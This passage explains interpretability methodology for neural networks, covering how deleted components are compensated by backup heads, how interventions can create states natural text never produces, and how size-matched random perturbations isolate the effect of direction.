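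Deleting a component can increase backup and reduce opposition at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup components contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress the answer lost almost all of their effect.

Later components can compensate for a deletion, so a small effect doesn't prove that the deleted vector contributed little. Holding those components at their original outputs would prevent compensation, but it would also remove every effect that normally passes through them. The experiment would then measure only the vector's direct effect, which is closer to what the norm and the projection share describe.

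### States the model never meets

A deletion can also leave the network in a state that no real text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common when researchers replace parts of hidden states. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the new state activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, because the model may then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

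Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the normal prompts. Some interventions then produced the expected answer only because they activated one of these pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying these cases, so a state can look ordinary and still lead to a misleading result.

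In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 percent for one type of optimized intervention on a verb-agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen's method can miss cases where only the combination of neuron values is unusual. They studied replacements chosen to produce a particular answer, so the figures may not apply to deletions, especially deletions of a large fraction of all value vectors.

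One can also control for size by comparing each deletion with other changes of equal size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this idea to an image model, measuring how much of an intervention's effect would result from any change of the same size at the same place. For a single contribution c_i, one could add random vectors of length ‖c_i‖ to the output and compare their effects with that of deleting c_i. Since all these changes have the same norm, any consistent difference in their effects must come from direction.
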